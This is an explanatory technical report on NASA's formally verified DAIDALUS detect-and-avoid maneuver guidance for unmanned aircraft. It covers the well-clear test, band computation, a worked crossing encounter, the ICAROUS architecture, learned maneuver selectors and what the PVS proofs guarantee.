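# Verified maneuver guidance and learned maneuver selection in unmanned aircraft

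## What is being separated, and why?

Detect and avoid (DAA) lets an unmanned aircraft notice other traffic and stay away from it. Some aircraft split this work between two programs. The first computes which changes of direction, speed or altitude will keep the aircraft clear of other traffic, and its developers have proved its core algorithms correct. The second picks one of those changes and passes it to the autopilot. It may be a fixed rule, an optimiser or a neural network trained in simulation, and it usually has no proof of correctness. The central example is NASA's *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid Algorithm*, in which Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues trained a neural network to choose among the maneuvers computed by DAIDALUS, the agency's verified DAA library.

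### From looking out of the window to measuring distance

The US federal regulation *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* (eCFR) requires everyone who operates an aircraft to "see and avoid other aircraft" when the weather allows. A pilot may not pass over, under or ahead of an aircraft that has the right of way "unless well clear". The rule gives no number for "well clear", so pilots in a cockpit judge it by eye, which remote pilots at a ground station cannot do.

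Detect and avoid (DAA) systems use sensors in place of a pilot's eyesight and calculations in place of a pilot's judgement. *DAIDALUS*, the 2015 paper that introduced the library, defines the task as the capability to "remain well clear from and avoid collisions with other airborne traffic". It calls the aircraft under guidance the ownship and every other aircraft an intruder. "Intruder" doesn't imply fault, since that aircraft may well have the right of way.

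Muñoz and colleagues turn "well clear" into a test that a computer can run on the positions and velocities of two aircraft. With their default thresholds, two aircraft lose well clear when they are within 450 feet of each other in altitude and also meet one of two horizontal conditions: they are already within 4,000 feet of each other, or they are on course to pass that close and the estimated time remaining is 35 seconds or less. The time condition is included because distance alone gives fast aircraft too little warning. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots cover 4,000 feet in about eight seconds. Aircraft can lose well clear without being close to colliding, because Muñoz and colleagues wanted a volume large enough to avoid worrying controllers and other pilots, but small enough not to disrupt traffic.

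### Finding the safe maneuvers and picking one

DAIDALUS predicts whether the ownship and an intruder will lose well clear, raises an alert if so, and finds maneuvers that would avoid a conflict. This maneuver guidance covers four dimensions: track (the direction of travel over the ground), ground speed, vertical speed and altitude. In each dimension, the software divides the ownship's possible values into intervals called bands, according to whether flying those values would lead to a conflict within a set lookahead time. A band free of predicted conflicts is called a conflict-free range. On a pilot's display, the track bands appear as coloured arcs on a compass ring, and the pilot steers toward a part of the ring without colour.

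Many maneuvers are usually acceptable. *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning* (Wang, Wu and Monk, 2021) describes an encounter that the ownship could resolve by turning left 30 degrees or more, or right by only 10. Simulations with human pilots showed that most would turn right and that pilots generally add a few degrees beyond the edge of the conflict band.

Making the smallest turn is a reasonable habit, but it ignores that the aircraft has to get back to its route, and the intruder may by then be in the way. Wang and colleagues computed whole detours, including the return, for 126 simulated encounters and found that it is usually better to turn toward the side from which the intruder is coming. In their records of human pilots, only about three-quarters of the horizontal maneuvers went that way. The best detour also depends on the job. A delivery drone should lose as little time as possible,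 whereas one inspecting a power line should stay close to the line even if that takes longer.

Some of the factors that the selector (this report's term for the person or program that picks the maneuver) has to weigh affect safety. DAIDALUS handles traffic, but its ranges don't account for obstacles or geofences, the virtual boundaries that an aircraft must stay inside or outside. A turn that avoids every intruder can therefore still lead into a building or a no-fly zone. The selector or a later step must catch such cases.

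### The pilot as the original selector

At first, a person selected the maneuver. RTCA, the US body that drafts technical standards for aviation, published DO-365, its minimum performance standards for DAA systems, in 2017. According to NASA, Appendix G of DO-365 includes DAIDALUS. Balachandran, Bajaj and their co-authors explain that DO-365 makes the pilot in command responsible for choosing among the types of maneuver offered and for flying the chosen one under the established rules.

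RTCA therefore built its requirements around suggestive guidance, which shows the pilot several options, rather than directive guidance, which gives a single instruction. This approach assumes that the pilot has time to think. Wang and colleagues give a lookahead time for alerts of one to two minutes. After a corrective alert, the milder of the two that call for a maneuver, the pilot is supposed to talk to air traffic control before maneuvering. A warning alert calls for immediate action. Once the conflict is over, the pilot uses the bands to help work out the way back to the route.

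This design is still current. NASA added a preferred direction, a form of directive guidance, alongside the bands in version 2 of DAIDALUS. In Europe, *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared bands with route guidance, both given to a remote pilot.

Relying on an operator to choose each maneuver is harder with small drones at low altitude. In their paper on the learned selector, Balachandran and his co-authors explain that there may be too many of these aircraft for operators to handle each conflict in time, and that radio links near the ground are prone to interruption. The second problem seems harder to solve. More operators could help with the number of conflicts, but when the link drops, nobody on the ground can choose a maneuver, however clear the display. Wang and colleagues, who consider larger aircraft,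 similarly write that directive guidance that plans the return to the route may be essential when the link is lost.

GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast that the commercial drone fleet would pass one million by the end of 2025 and reach 1.18 million by 2029. Helicopters, gliders, crop dusters and small planes often fly below 500 feet, where drones also fly. By December 2025 the FAA had granted more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Most of these relied on receiving the position broadcasts of crewed aircraft. GAO describes avoidance maneuvers as largely manual, although some drones carry software that maneuvers without the operator. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general US rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which was still under federal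 review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

### How ICAROUS divides the work

With its ICAROUS software architecture, NASA moved the choice of maneuver from the pilot to software. NASA's *A Brief Introduction* gives the aim as flight beyond visual line of sight without constant human supervision. ICAROUS runs on a second computer beside the autopilot. The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and follows waypoints, while ICAROUS decides when to depart from the flight plan and sends the autopilot commands to follow.

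Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, in *ICAROUS*, the first paper on the architecture, sketched its logic in four stages:

1. A detector identifies a danger, such as a predicted loss of well clear or an approaching geofence.
2. A resolver computes ranges of maneuvers that avoid it within the aircraft's performance limits.
3. An optimiser picks one maneuver to suit the mission.
4. A final function checks that the pick meets set criteria.

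The sketch marks every stage as formally verified except the optimiser. Consiglio and colleagues accepted this from the start because software that chooses well for a specific mission tends to be too complex for current proof techniques. They argue that if the optimiser fails to reach an answer, the resolver still guarantees a correct maneuver, though not an optimised one.

That fallback works only if a conflict-free maneuver exists. Muñoz and colleagues allow for encounters in which conflict bands cover every value the ownship can fly. No selector can then avoid a loss of well clear, so DAIDALUS computes recovery bands, the ranges of maneuvers that regain it as quickly as the aircraft's performance allows.

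The second version of ICAROUS spread these functions over separate applications that exchange messages. *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems with Distributed Onboard Services*, by Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, describes monitors that watch for conflicts with traffic, geofences and the flight plan, resolvers that compute ways to resolve them, and a decision maker that calls on the resolvers. The decision maker overrides the mission's commands until the conflict ends, and then the mission resumes. DAIDALUS supplies the traffic functions. In the flight tests, well clear was a cylinder 12 metres in radius and 100 metres high. The thresholds are settings, so "well clear" for a small drone may mean a much smaller distance than 4,000 feet.

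For traffic, DAIDALUS supplies the conflict-free ranges in the four dimensions, and the path-planning function of ICAROUS selects one maneuver from them for the autopilot. The function also computes a maneuver that returns the aircraft to its route once the conflict is over. This maneuver must also be conflict-free and within the mission's constraints.

Originally, the user set a default type of maneuver, and ICAROUS used it in every encounter. NASA names track changes as the standard response to traffic. ICAROUS thus avoided traffic automatically before any learning was added. *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations* (Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) evaluated aircraft that detected conflicts and maneuvered by themselves while staying inside the mission's boundaries. A fixed default is easy to predict but can be wasteful,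 because a drone that always turns will leave its route even when slowing down for a few seconds would have let the other aircraft pass.

NASA kept optimisation out of DAIDALUS, which has been proved correct, by adding a separate selector on top. Engineers can therefore replace the selector without proving DAIDALUS correct again. NASA could instead have optimised the avoidance maneuvers directly, as the designers of ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, do. They use a reward function to optimise the advisories. This produces large lookup tables, which Balachandran, Bajaj and their co-authors call a challenge to verify.

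### Proof on one side, learning on the other

Formal verification means proving mathematically that an algorithm meets a written specification. Engineers state what they assume about the inputs and what must be true of the output. They then prove that for every input that fits the assumptions, the algorithm finishes and its output has the required property. For DAIDALUS they used the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program from the research institute SRI International in which a person guides the proof and the machine checks the steps. Unlike testing, which samples a finite number of encounters, a proof covers every encounter that fits its assumptions, but it does not cover any others.

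A policy is a rule that maps the observed situation to an action. "Always turn" is a crude policy. A neural network can store a much more detailed one in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

Reinforcement learning is a way to set those weights by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *R*, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, training shifts the policy toward actions that raise the expected total

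E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where *t* counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. The designers express what they want through the reward, for instance by penalising a loss of well clear and long detours. But a penalty only makes an outcome unattractive on average over the encounters in training. It does not exclude that outcome in any particular encounter, which is exactly what a proof is for.

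The two-layer design is meant to combine verified guidance with learned selection. Balachandran, Bajaj and their co-authors argue that any single maneuver from the DAIDALUS ranges is conflict-free "regardless of the selection logic". They conclude that a learned selector preserves the formal properties and ensures the safety of the aircraft. They also caution that an optimising selector may behave non-deterministically or fail to converge, and that engineers need to understand these effects before using one in a safety-critical system.

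They argue from a property of one maneuver to the safety of an aircraft, which is a different thing. Balachandran and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, are more guarded in their paper on the second version of ICAROUS. They write that a simple avoidance maneuver prevents the conflict it addresses, but does not predict later conflicts and may leave other kinds unresolved. A flight can involve many such maneuvers, each of which changes the situation in which the selector makes its next choice. When a learned program picks among the offered maneuvers, whether a proof about them still protects the aircraft may therefore depend on whether one considers a single maneuver or a whole flight.

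## How are the conflict-free ranges computed?

DAIDALUS finds conflict-free maneuvers by testing whether the predicted paths of both aircraft stay well clear of each other up to the lookahead time. It repeats this test for each track, speed or altitude the ownship could choose.

### The well-clear test

DAIDALUS takes the position and velocity of each aircraft, projects them onto a plane tangent to the Earth at the ownship's position, and subtracts the intruder's values from the ownship's. This gives the horizontal relative position *s*, the horizontal relative velocity *v*, the altitude difference s_z and the vertical speed difference v_z. The calculation can then treat the intruder as stationary and the ownship as moving past it with horizontal velocity *v*.

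Muñoz and colleagues build the test from four quantities:

- Time to closest approach: t_cpa = −(s · v) / v²
- Horizontal miss distance: d_cpa = ‖s + t_cpa v‖
- Modified tau: τ_mod = (DMOD² − s²) / (s · v)
- Time to co-altitude: t_coa = −s_z / v_z

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and s² and v² are squared lengths. The dot product s · v is negative while the aircraft are getting closer horizontally. The miss distance is how close they would pass if both flew straight on. Modified tau estimates the time left until they pass, and time to co-altitude is the time until they reach the same height. If the aircraft are not converging, the software sets the corresponding time to −1, which fails the conditions below.

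Two aircraft have lost well clear when both of these lines are true:

- Horizontal: ‖s‖ ≤ DMOD, or (d_cpa ≤ HMD and 0 ≤ τ_mod ≤ TAUMOD)
- Vertical: |s_z| ≤ ZTHR, or 0 ≤ t_coa ≤ TCOA

The names in capitals are the thresholds. DAIDALUS assumes that HMD and DMOD are equal.

| Threshold | What it limits | DO-365 value |
|---|---|---|
| DMOD | Current horizontal distance | 4,000 ft |
| HMD | Horizontal miss distance | 4,000 ft |
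| TAUMOD | Modified tau | 35 s |
| ZTHR | Current altitude difference | 450 ft |
| TCOA | Time to co-altitude | 0 s |

With TCOA at zero, the vertical time condition has no effect, and only the 450 feet matter.

Modified tau subtracts DMOD² because distance divided by closing speed is a poor estimate of the time left when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 10 knots, that estimate would fall to 35 seconds only when the aircraft were about 590 feet apart. With the subtraction, the same pair reaches 35 seconds at about 4,300 feet, just outside the 4,000-foot circle. A pair approaching head-on at 300 knots reaches 35 seconds at about 18,600 feet, when the aircraft are 29 seconds from the circle and 37 seconds from meeting.

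The time condition also has a historical reason. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, by Chen, Gill and colleagues, explains that the well-clear volume in DO-365 was made large enough to contain most of the region where TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend, in order to keep drones out of that region. TCAS II uses similar distance and time variables.

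### Predicting a loss of well clear

The test describes one instant. To look ahead, DAIDALUS moves both aircraft along straight lines at constant velocity and calculates when a loss of well clear would begin and end. It first finds the period in which the altitude difference will be within the threshold. Inside that period, it looks for the time *t* at which modified tau drops to TAUMOD. Replacing *s* with s + tv in the definition of modified tau and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

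v²t² + (2 s · v + TAUMOD v²) t + s² + TAUMOD (s · v) − DMOD² = 0

Its smaller root is the time when the loss starts, provided the miss distance is within the threshold. The loss ends when the aircraft have passed each other and are more than DMOD apart again. If the 300-knot pair starts 30,000 feet apart at the same altitude, the loss starts in about 23 seconds and ends in about 67. With a lookahead time of 60 seconds, DAIDALUS would report a loss from 23 to 60 seconds.

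One interval is enough to describe the result because two aircraft in straight flight can lose well clear at most once. In his slides *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems*, Muñoz (2015) lists this as a property of the well-clear definition, along with symmetry, which means that both aircraft in a pair reach the same answer about whether they are well clear.

### Searching the ownship's options

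So far the ownship has only flown straight on. To compute bands, DAIDALUS has to ask the same question about every other value in a dimension. The procedure that Muñoz and colleagues published in 2015 works as follows:

1. Take the latest position and velocity of every aircraft.
2. Choose one dimension, such as track, and start from the ownship's current value.
3. Change the value by one small step, and move the ownship along the path it would fly while making that change. Move the intruder in a straight line for the same length of time.
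4. Test whether the aircraft have lost well clear at that moment. If so, mark this value and all those beyond it as conflicts, because the ownship could reach them only by flying through the loss.
5. Otherwise, let the ownship hold the new value and fly straight for the rest of the lookahead time. If this leads to a loss of well clear, mark the step as a conflict.
6. Continue to the end of the permitted range, then return to the current value and search in the other direction.

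Neighbouring conflict steps form a conflict band, and the remaining values between the minimum and maximum are conflict-free. By default, track changes in steps of 1 degree at a turn rate of 3 degrees per second. Ground speed changes in steps of 1 knot and vertical speed in steps of 10 feet per minute, both at an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the user sets the rates to zero, the software assumes the ownship changes velocity instantly.

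The software computes altitude ranges slightly differently, because the ownship has to climb or descend to a new altitude and then level off. According to NASA's manual for version 2, it uses a vertical rate as well as an acceleration. If the software receives a wind vector, it gives headings and airspeeds instead of tracks and ground speeds.

DAIDALUS varies one of the four dimensions at a time and leaves the others unchanged, so it does not check a turn combined with a change of speed.

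The DAIDALUS library doesn't store earlier aircraft states. It recomputes the bands at each time step, for example once a second. If an intruder's last report is older than the ownship's, DAIDALUS projects the intruder's position forward along a straight line to the time of the ownship's report. The program that calls the library handles any filtering or merging of sensor data.

### A crossing encounter

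In this simplified example, a disc 20 metres in radius replaces the well-clear volume, the ownship can change its velocity instantly, and both drones are at the same altitude. Distances are in metres, and the axes point east and north.

The ownship is at (0, 0) and flies east at 10 m/s. The intruder is at (100, −100) and flies north at 10 m/s. Both will be at (100, 0) in ten seconds, so they will collide unless one of them maneuvers.

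The ownship's velocity relative to the intruder is (10, 0) − (0, 10) = (10, −10). This points southeast, straight at the intruder, which is √(100² + 100²) = 141.4 metres away. Seen from the ownship, the disc of radius 20 metres around the intruder extends arcsin(20/141.4) = 8.13 degrees to either side of its centre. The ownship is therefore in conflict whenever its relative velocity points within 8.13 degrees of the direction to the intruder, that is, between 36.87 and 53.13 degrees to the right of east.

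Suppose the ownship keeps flying east but changes its speed to *g*. Its relative velocity becomes (g, −10), which points to the right of east at an angle with tangent 10/g. The tangents of the two limiting angles are 3/4 and 4/3, so the drones are in conflict when 10/g lies between these values. The conflict-free speeds are those below 7.5 m/s, where the intruder crosses first, and those above 13.3 m/s, where the ownship crosses first.

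Now suppose the ownship turns but keeps its speed. Because both drones fly at 10 m/s, its relative velocity turns by only half as much as the ownship does. The ownship therefore has to turn left or right by more than 2 × 8.13 = 16.3 degrees.

A formula from Maddalon, Butler and colleagues (2009), in *A Mathematical Basis for the Safety Analysis of Conflict Prevention Algorithms*, confirms the speeds. The edges of a band are the values at which the relative path just touches the disc. For a disc of radius *D*, this happens when

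|s · v| = R |s_x v_y − s_y v_x|, where R = √(s² − D²) / D

Here s = (−100, 100) and v = (g, −10), so R = √(20,000 − 400)/20 = 7. The condition becomes 100g + 1,000 = 7 × |1,000 − 100g|, and its two solutions are g = 7.5 and g ≈ 13.3.

The ranges also depend on the lookahead time. Any lookahead time of 12 seconds or more gives the ranges above. With less than 8 seconds, DAIDALUS would find no conflict because none of the maneuvers would bring the drones within 20 metres of each other that soon, even though they are on course to collide.

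### What gradual maneuvers change

Real aircraft take time to turn. The table compares the instant changes with the default rates in DAIDALUS, using the same disc and a lookahead time of 30 seconds.

| Maneuver | Conflict-free if instant | Conflict-free at default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Below 7.5 m/s | Below 7.3 m/s |
| Speed up | Above 13.3 m/s | Above 13.8 m/s |
| Turn left | More than 16.3° | More than about 31° |
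| Turn right | More than 16.3° | None |

The conflict-free speeds hardly change, because the ownship needs less than two seconds to reach them, but the conflict-free turns change a lot. At 3 degrees per second, a right turn takes the ownship toward the intruder before it has turned far enough to pass behind. After about eight seconds, the drones are within 20 metres of each other and the ownship has turned only 25 degrees. Step 4 of the procedure then marks every remaining right turn as a conflict. A left turn avoids the conflict because the ownship starts to fly in roughly the same direction as the intruder, so they approach each other more slowly.

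A more agile drone would have both options. Chen and colleagues assumed a turn rate of 7 degrees per second for small unmanned aircraft, and at that rate a turn of just over 19 degrees in either direction is enough. The conflict-free ranges are therefore only as accurate as the performance figures in the configuration file. If an operator enters a higher turn rate than the aircraft can achieve, DAIDALUS will offer turns that the aircraft cannot complete in time.

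### Adding more intruders

DAIDALUS computes the conflict values for each intruder separately and then takes their union, so a value is conflict-free only if it is conflict-free for every intruder. This matters in busy airspace because, as Maddalon and colleagues explain, a maneuver that resolves one conflict can cause another, which may occur sooner than the original.

Suppose a second drone hovers at (100, −50) in the crossing encounter. The ownship would pass 50 metres from it by flying straight on, so the hovering drone blocks no speeds, but it does block instant right turns of between 16.3 and 36.9 degrees. Together, the two drones block every instant turn from 16.3 degrees left to 36.9 degrees right. A program that checked only the original intruder might choose a right turn of 20 degrees and fly within 20 metres of the second drone.

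With enough intruders, the union of conflict ranges can cover, or saturate, a whole dimension even though the ownship could have avoided each intruder alone.

Searching in steps can miss conflicts with the hovering drone. The 2015 pseudocode tests one value and applies the result to the whole step up to the next value. With steps of 1 degree, DAIDALUS would test a right turn of 16 degrees against the hovering drone, find no conflict, and leave everything up to 17 degrees unmarked. But a turn of 16.9 degrees passes the drone at 18.8 metres, slightly inside the disc. (In this encounter, the missed turns also conflict with the crossing drone, so they are marked anyway.) Maddalon and colleagues object that stepwise searches in general miss some values that conflict and mark others that don't. Smaller steps reduce the error but take longer to compute.

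For this reason, they preferred to calculate the edges exactly, using tangents as above, and then test one value between each pair of edges. However, their formulas assume that velocity changes instantly, and they did not prove that their complete algorithms were correct. DAIDALUS's stepwise search can follow a gradual turn, but it locates the edges less precisely.

### How the disc differs from the DO-365 volume

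The 20-metre disc is close in size to the 12-metre cylinder that NASA used in its ICAROUS flight tests. The DO-365 volume is about 61 times as wide as the disc. Two drones 141 metres apart at the same altitude have already lost well clear by that standard, so no change of speed or track could prevent it.

The disc also has no height. Under DO-365, the ownship may fly directly over an intruder if it is more than 450 feet above, so it can avoid a conflict by climbing or descending.

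The third difference is the time condition, which makes a loss of well clear begin earlier. For the head-on pair at 300 knots, the loss begins at 18,600 feet instead of 4,000. The ownship therefore has to maneuver sooner, and it can lose well clear in the middle of a gradual turn while the intruder is still miles away. For an ownship that changes its velocity instantly and then flies straight, the condition does not change which values eventually lead to a loss of well clear. HMD equals DMOD, so any path that would pass within 4,000 feet eventually enters the 4,000-foot circle even without the time condition.

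The volume's shape and size therefore change with the closing speed and direction of the two aircraft. In an example encounter, Muñoz plots a violation area of 6.1 square nautical miles, seen from above, compared with about 1.4 for a circle with a radius of 4,000 feet.

Some definitions are closer to the disc. Chen and colleagues studied intruders that carry no transponder. TCAS II cannot detect these intruders, so the aircraft did not need to stay out of its alerting region. In simulations that used DAIDALUS, they compared the DO-365 definition with four smaller ones. One of the four was a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet, the same 450-foot height threshold as DO-365 and no time condition. The four smaller definitions gave comparable safety, and they preferred the cylinder because of the timing of its alerts.

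### What the labels mean

The first version of the procedure labelled values NONE (no conflict), CONFLICT, or RECOVERY. Version 2 of DAIDALUS divides conflicts by urgency. MID leads to a corrective alert and NEAR to a warning alert. In the DO-365 settings, both alerts use the same distances, but a corrective alert applies up to 55 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear and a warning alert up to 25 seconds before it. These settings switch off FAR, the label for preventive alerts, which are the mildest. UNKNOWN marks values outside the configured limits.

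If a band contains the ownship's current value, the ownship is already on course for a loss of well clear, and the selector has to choose a maneuver. Such a band appears in all four dimensions at once, because the current track, speed, vertical speed and altitude all describe the same flight path. NASA's manual calls the other bands peripheral. They warn against maneuvers that the ownship has not made, and they differ between dimensions. In the crossing encounter, for example, the hovering drone adds a peripheral band in track but none in ground speed.

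The bands are usually wider than the definition requires. NASA's manual for version 1 has an unbuffered setting, with DMOD and HMD both at 0.66 nautical miles (about 4,000 feet), and a buffered setting, with both at 1.0. Chen and colleagues also enlarged the miss distance, by a factor of 1.52, to allow for maneuvering intruders and surveillance errors. A value just outside a buffered band would still leave the two aircraft about a nautical mile apart if both flew as predicted.

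*Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes how later versions of DAIDALUS can account for uncertain positions and velocities and can change the well-clear volume during operation. An aircraft can then use one volume in cruising flight and another near an airport.

### When no conflict-free value is left

To compute recovery bands for a saturated dimension, DAIDALUS ignores any loss of well clear before some time *B*, as long as the aircraft stay a set minimum distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. After *B*, they must stay well clear until the lookahead time.

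The software raises *B* from zero until at least one value passes. The smallest such *B* is the time to recovery, and the values that pass form the recovery band. If no *B* before the lookahead time works, the whole dimension stays in conflict and DAIDALUS suggests no maneuver in it.

Version 2 may also reduce the minimum distance. If no value respects the configured distance, the software multiplies it by a factor *f* below 1 and tries again, so after *n* reductions it protects only fⁿ of the original distance. It stops when the distance reaches the size of a near mid-air collision, which Chen and colleagues define as less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It reports the number of reductions, which a selector can use to determine how close the recovery maneuver may bring the two aircraft.

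A recovery band therefore gives much weaker assurance than a conflict-free range. The ownship may already have lost well clear or be about to, and two recovery maneuvers can leave very different distances between the aircraft. In the reference configuration, DAIDALUS provides no recovery bands once the aircraft are inside the cylinder defined by DMOD and ZTHR, but in the configurations meant for real aircraft, it continues to provide them until a near mid-air collision.

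Recovery guidance can also be unstable. Chen and colleagues examined a few simulated encounters that ended in near mid-air collisions. An intruder maneuvered close to the ownship and saturated the heading bands, and the recovery guidance then switched between left and right several times during the turn. Combined with the simulated pilot's delay in responding, the switching could lead to one aircraft chasing the other.

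### From a range to a single value

Bands leave the choice of value open, but directive guidance narrows it to one value in each dimension, by default the conflict-free value closest to the ownship's current velocity. In the crossing encounter with instant changes, the suggested speed would be 7.5 m/s, because slowing down by 2.5 m/s is a smaller change than speeding up by 3.3 m/s. For track, 16.3 degrees left and 16.3 degrees right are equally close, but left is closer once the hovering drone is there.

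The calling program can request the nearest conflict-free value on either side, or let DAIDALUS recommend a side. If a side has none, DAIDALUS returns infinity for it. An optional persistence setting can make DAIDALUS return a value other than the closest one.

Directive guidance is already a simple selector with a fixed rule, which is to change as little as possible. But this rule works only within one dimension. It provides no way to compare a turn of 16.3 degrees with a speed reduction of 2.5 m/s, because the two have different units and different drawbacks, so something else has to choose between dimensions.

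## What has been proved about the ranges, and on what assumptions?

Any selector that chooses between the DAIDALUS ranges relies on their labels. If DAIDALUS labels a conflicting value as conflict-free, even a perfect selector may pick it. NASA researchers have proved that this mislabeling cannot happen under certain assumptions, but their most detailed published proof covers a simpler problem than the one DAIDALUS solves.

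### What makes a band correct

Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek (2010), in *Formal Verification of Air Traffic Conflict Prevention Bands Algorithms*, proved results about bands for track, ground speed and vertical speed. They surround the intruder with a cylinder of radius D and half-height H, typically 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet. There is no time condition as in the well-clear test. If *s* and *v* now stand for relative position and velocity in three dimensions, the aircraft are in conflict when, at some time *t* between 0 and the lookahead time T,

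‖s_xy + t v_xy‖ < D and |s_z + t v_z| < H

Let ν(x) be the ownship's velocity after it changes one quantity, such as its track, to the value *x*, and let v_i be the intruder's velocity. An algorithm is correct if, for every band between two edges A and B, one of these statements holds and the label matches it:

- Conflict band: for every *x* between A and B, the relative velocity ν(x) − v_i leads to a conflict.
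- Conflict-free range: for no *x* between A and B does ν(x) − v_i lead to a conflict.

This combines two guarantees. Soundness means that every value labelled conflict-free really is, which protects the aircraft. An algorithm could be sound by labelling every value as a conflict, but then the selector would have nothing to choose from. Completeness means that every value labelled as a conflict really is one, so the algorithm doesn't withhold safe maneuvers.

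### How the proof locates the edges

A program cannot test every possible track, because there are infinitely many. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek therefore expressed how close the aircraft will come as a single number:

Ω(v) = the minimum, for t from 0 to T, of max(‖s_xy + t v_xy‖ / D, |s_z + t v_z| / H)

There is a conflict if and only if Ω is below 1, except when the ownship starts exactly on the cylinder's surface, which needs a separate definition. Ω varies continuously with track and speed, so it can get from above 1 to below 1 only by passing through 1. The algorithm calculates every track or speed at which Ω equals 1, sorts these values, and tests the midpoint between each neighbouring pair with a conflict detector that NASA had already verified. The result for the midpoint applies to the whole band between the two values.

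To see why, suppose a conflict-free range contained a conflicting value. Ω would be above 1 at the range's midpoint and below 1 at that value, so it would equal 1 somewhere between them. But the algorithm places an edge wherever Ω equals 1, so the two points could not be in the same range.

In the crossing encounter from the previous section, with instant speed changes and a lookahead time of 30 seconds, an ownship flying east at speed *g* has

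Ω(g) = 5 |10 − g| / √(g² + 100)

This equals 1 at g = 7.5 and g ≈ 13.3. If the drone can fly at 5 to 15 m/s, these two values divide its speeds into three bands, and testing one speed in each band is enough to cover them all. At the midpoints of 6.25, 10.4 and 14.2 m/s, Ω is 1.59, 0.14 and 1.20, so only the middle band is in conflict.

In three dimensions, Ω can equal 1 in four ways:

1. The ownship's relative path just touches the side of the cylinder.
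2. The path reaches the side exactly at the lookahead time.
3. The path touches the rim, coming within the radius just as it leaves the cylinder's height range, or the reverse.
4. The path reaches the top or bottom exactly at the lookahead time.

For track changes, the algorithm calculates up to ten candidate edges from these cases and adds 0 and 360 degrees. Most of the proof shows that the formulas find every edge, because missing one can give part of a band the wrong label. An extra candidate is harmless because it only splits a band in two.

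### What the proof found that testing had missed

The theorem prover PVS checks every step of a proof, so its users cannot skip special cases as they might in a written argument. *How Formal Methods Impels Discovery*, by Butler, Hagen and colleagues, describes how much this changed their algorithms. Two of them began the project in February 2008. It took almost two years, much longer than they expected, and four more researchers joined.

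Their fallback was to run the verified detector at every 0.1 degree of track, but this might have been too slow with many aircraft to check every second. Their first attempt to calculate the edges directly used trigonometry and led to a fourth-order polynomial in the sine of the track angle. They could have programmed the solution in a day or two but did not know how to verify it. A colleague then suggested solving for the velocity vector first and converting it to an angle only at the end, which made the proof manageable.

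The team published its algorithms in 2009, before it had finished the proof. The functions that calculate the edges had passed more than 10,000 test cases without an error, but during the proof Butler and colleagues found that they missed some edges, so a conflict band could appear as conflict-free. All the missing edges came from extremely rare cases in which Ω stays at exactly 1 over a whole range of values, as can happen when the ownship is exactly on the boundary of the intruder's protected zone. A test suite is unlikely to include such a case. An aircraft would rarely encounter one either, so the fault was probably a small risk in practice. The team repaired the functions and completed the three-dimensional proof in December 2009.

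The work also changed how the software merges the bands of several intruders. The original Java program appeared to work, but it had about 400 lines and many special cases. When the researchers tried to specify what it should do, they replaced it with two set operations, union and difference, which they could describe in a paragraph. They also noticed that the Java program left unclear whether the value at an edge belonged to the band on its left or right.

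### From the early bands to DAIDALUS

The 2010 theorem does not directly cover DAIDALUS, because DAIDALUS uses a well-clear volume with a time condition and lets the ownship change velocity gradually. NASA's researchers proved separate results for these two features.

The NASA team began with the well-clear volume. While an expert panel was choosing a definition of well clear for unmanned aircraft, the team proposed properties that any definition should have and used PVS to check the candidates. According to Muñoz, this helped to rule out two of the three proposed definitions. One of the properties is that two aircraft in straight flight lose well clear at most once. The test has this property because its horizontal and vertical conditions each hold during at most one interval on a straight course. A loss of well clear requires both conditions, and two intervals can overlap in only one stretch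 of time.

*Formal Methods in the Field Air* (Dutle, 2024) lists two more properties. If two aircraft in straight flight lose well clear, the interval of that loss includes their closest approach, so an alert cannot disappear before they have passed each other. Smaller thresholds produce a volume that lies inside the one produced by larger thresholds, so alerts escalate in the right order.

Dutle also summarises what the team proved about DAIDALUS itself. The detection algorithm returns an interval that contains a time *t* if and only if the projected aircraft will have lost well clear at *t*. If DAIDALUS labels a maneuver NONE, there will be no conflict within the lookahead time, either during the gradual turn or speed change or during the straight flight that follows.

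The statement about maneuvers guarantees that a value labelled NONE is free of conflict, but a value labelled as a conflict may still be safe. A selector may therefore miss some safe options.

| What was proved | Ownship's motion | Volume | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands of 2010 | Instant change, then straight | Cylinder | Sound and complete |
| DAIDALUS detection | Straight | Well-clear volume | Exact interval of loss |
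| DAIDALUS bands | Gradual change, then straight | Well-clear volume | Sound |

DAIDALUS searches in steps, so it can miss a conflicting value that lies between two of them. Dutle's statement of the guarantee in the last row does not mention steps, so it seems safest to apply the guarantee only to the values that DAIDALUS tests. At 200 knots, two tracks that differ by 1 degree are about 350 feet apart after a minute, so within that minute an untested track could cut into the 4,000-foot radius by only about 350 feet at most. The buffered configuration adds about 2,000 feet to that radius.

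### From the proofs to the code

NASA describes its PVS specification as covering the core algorithms of DAIDALUS. The proofs apply to this specification, which is a mathematical model. Aircraft run Java or C++ programs, so the developers need other evidence that the code behaves like the model.

Butler and colleagues made this easier by writing their algorithms using only the executable parts of PVS, then translating them by hand. They wrote their own vector and set libraries because existing ones behaved differently in Java and C++.

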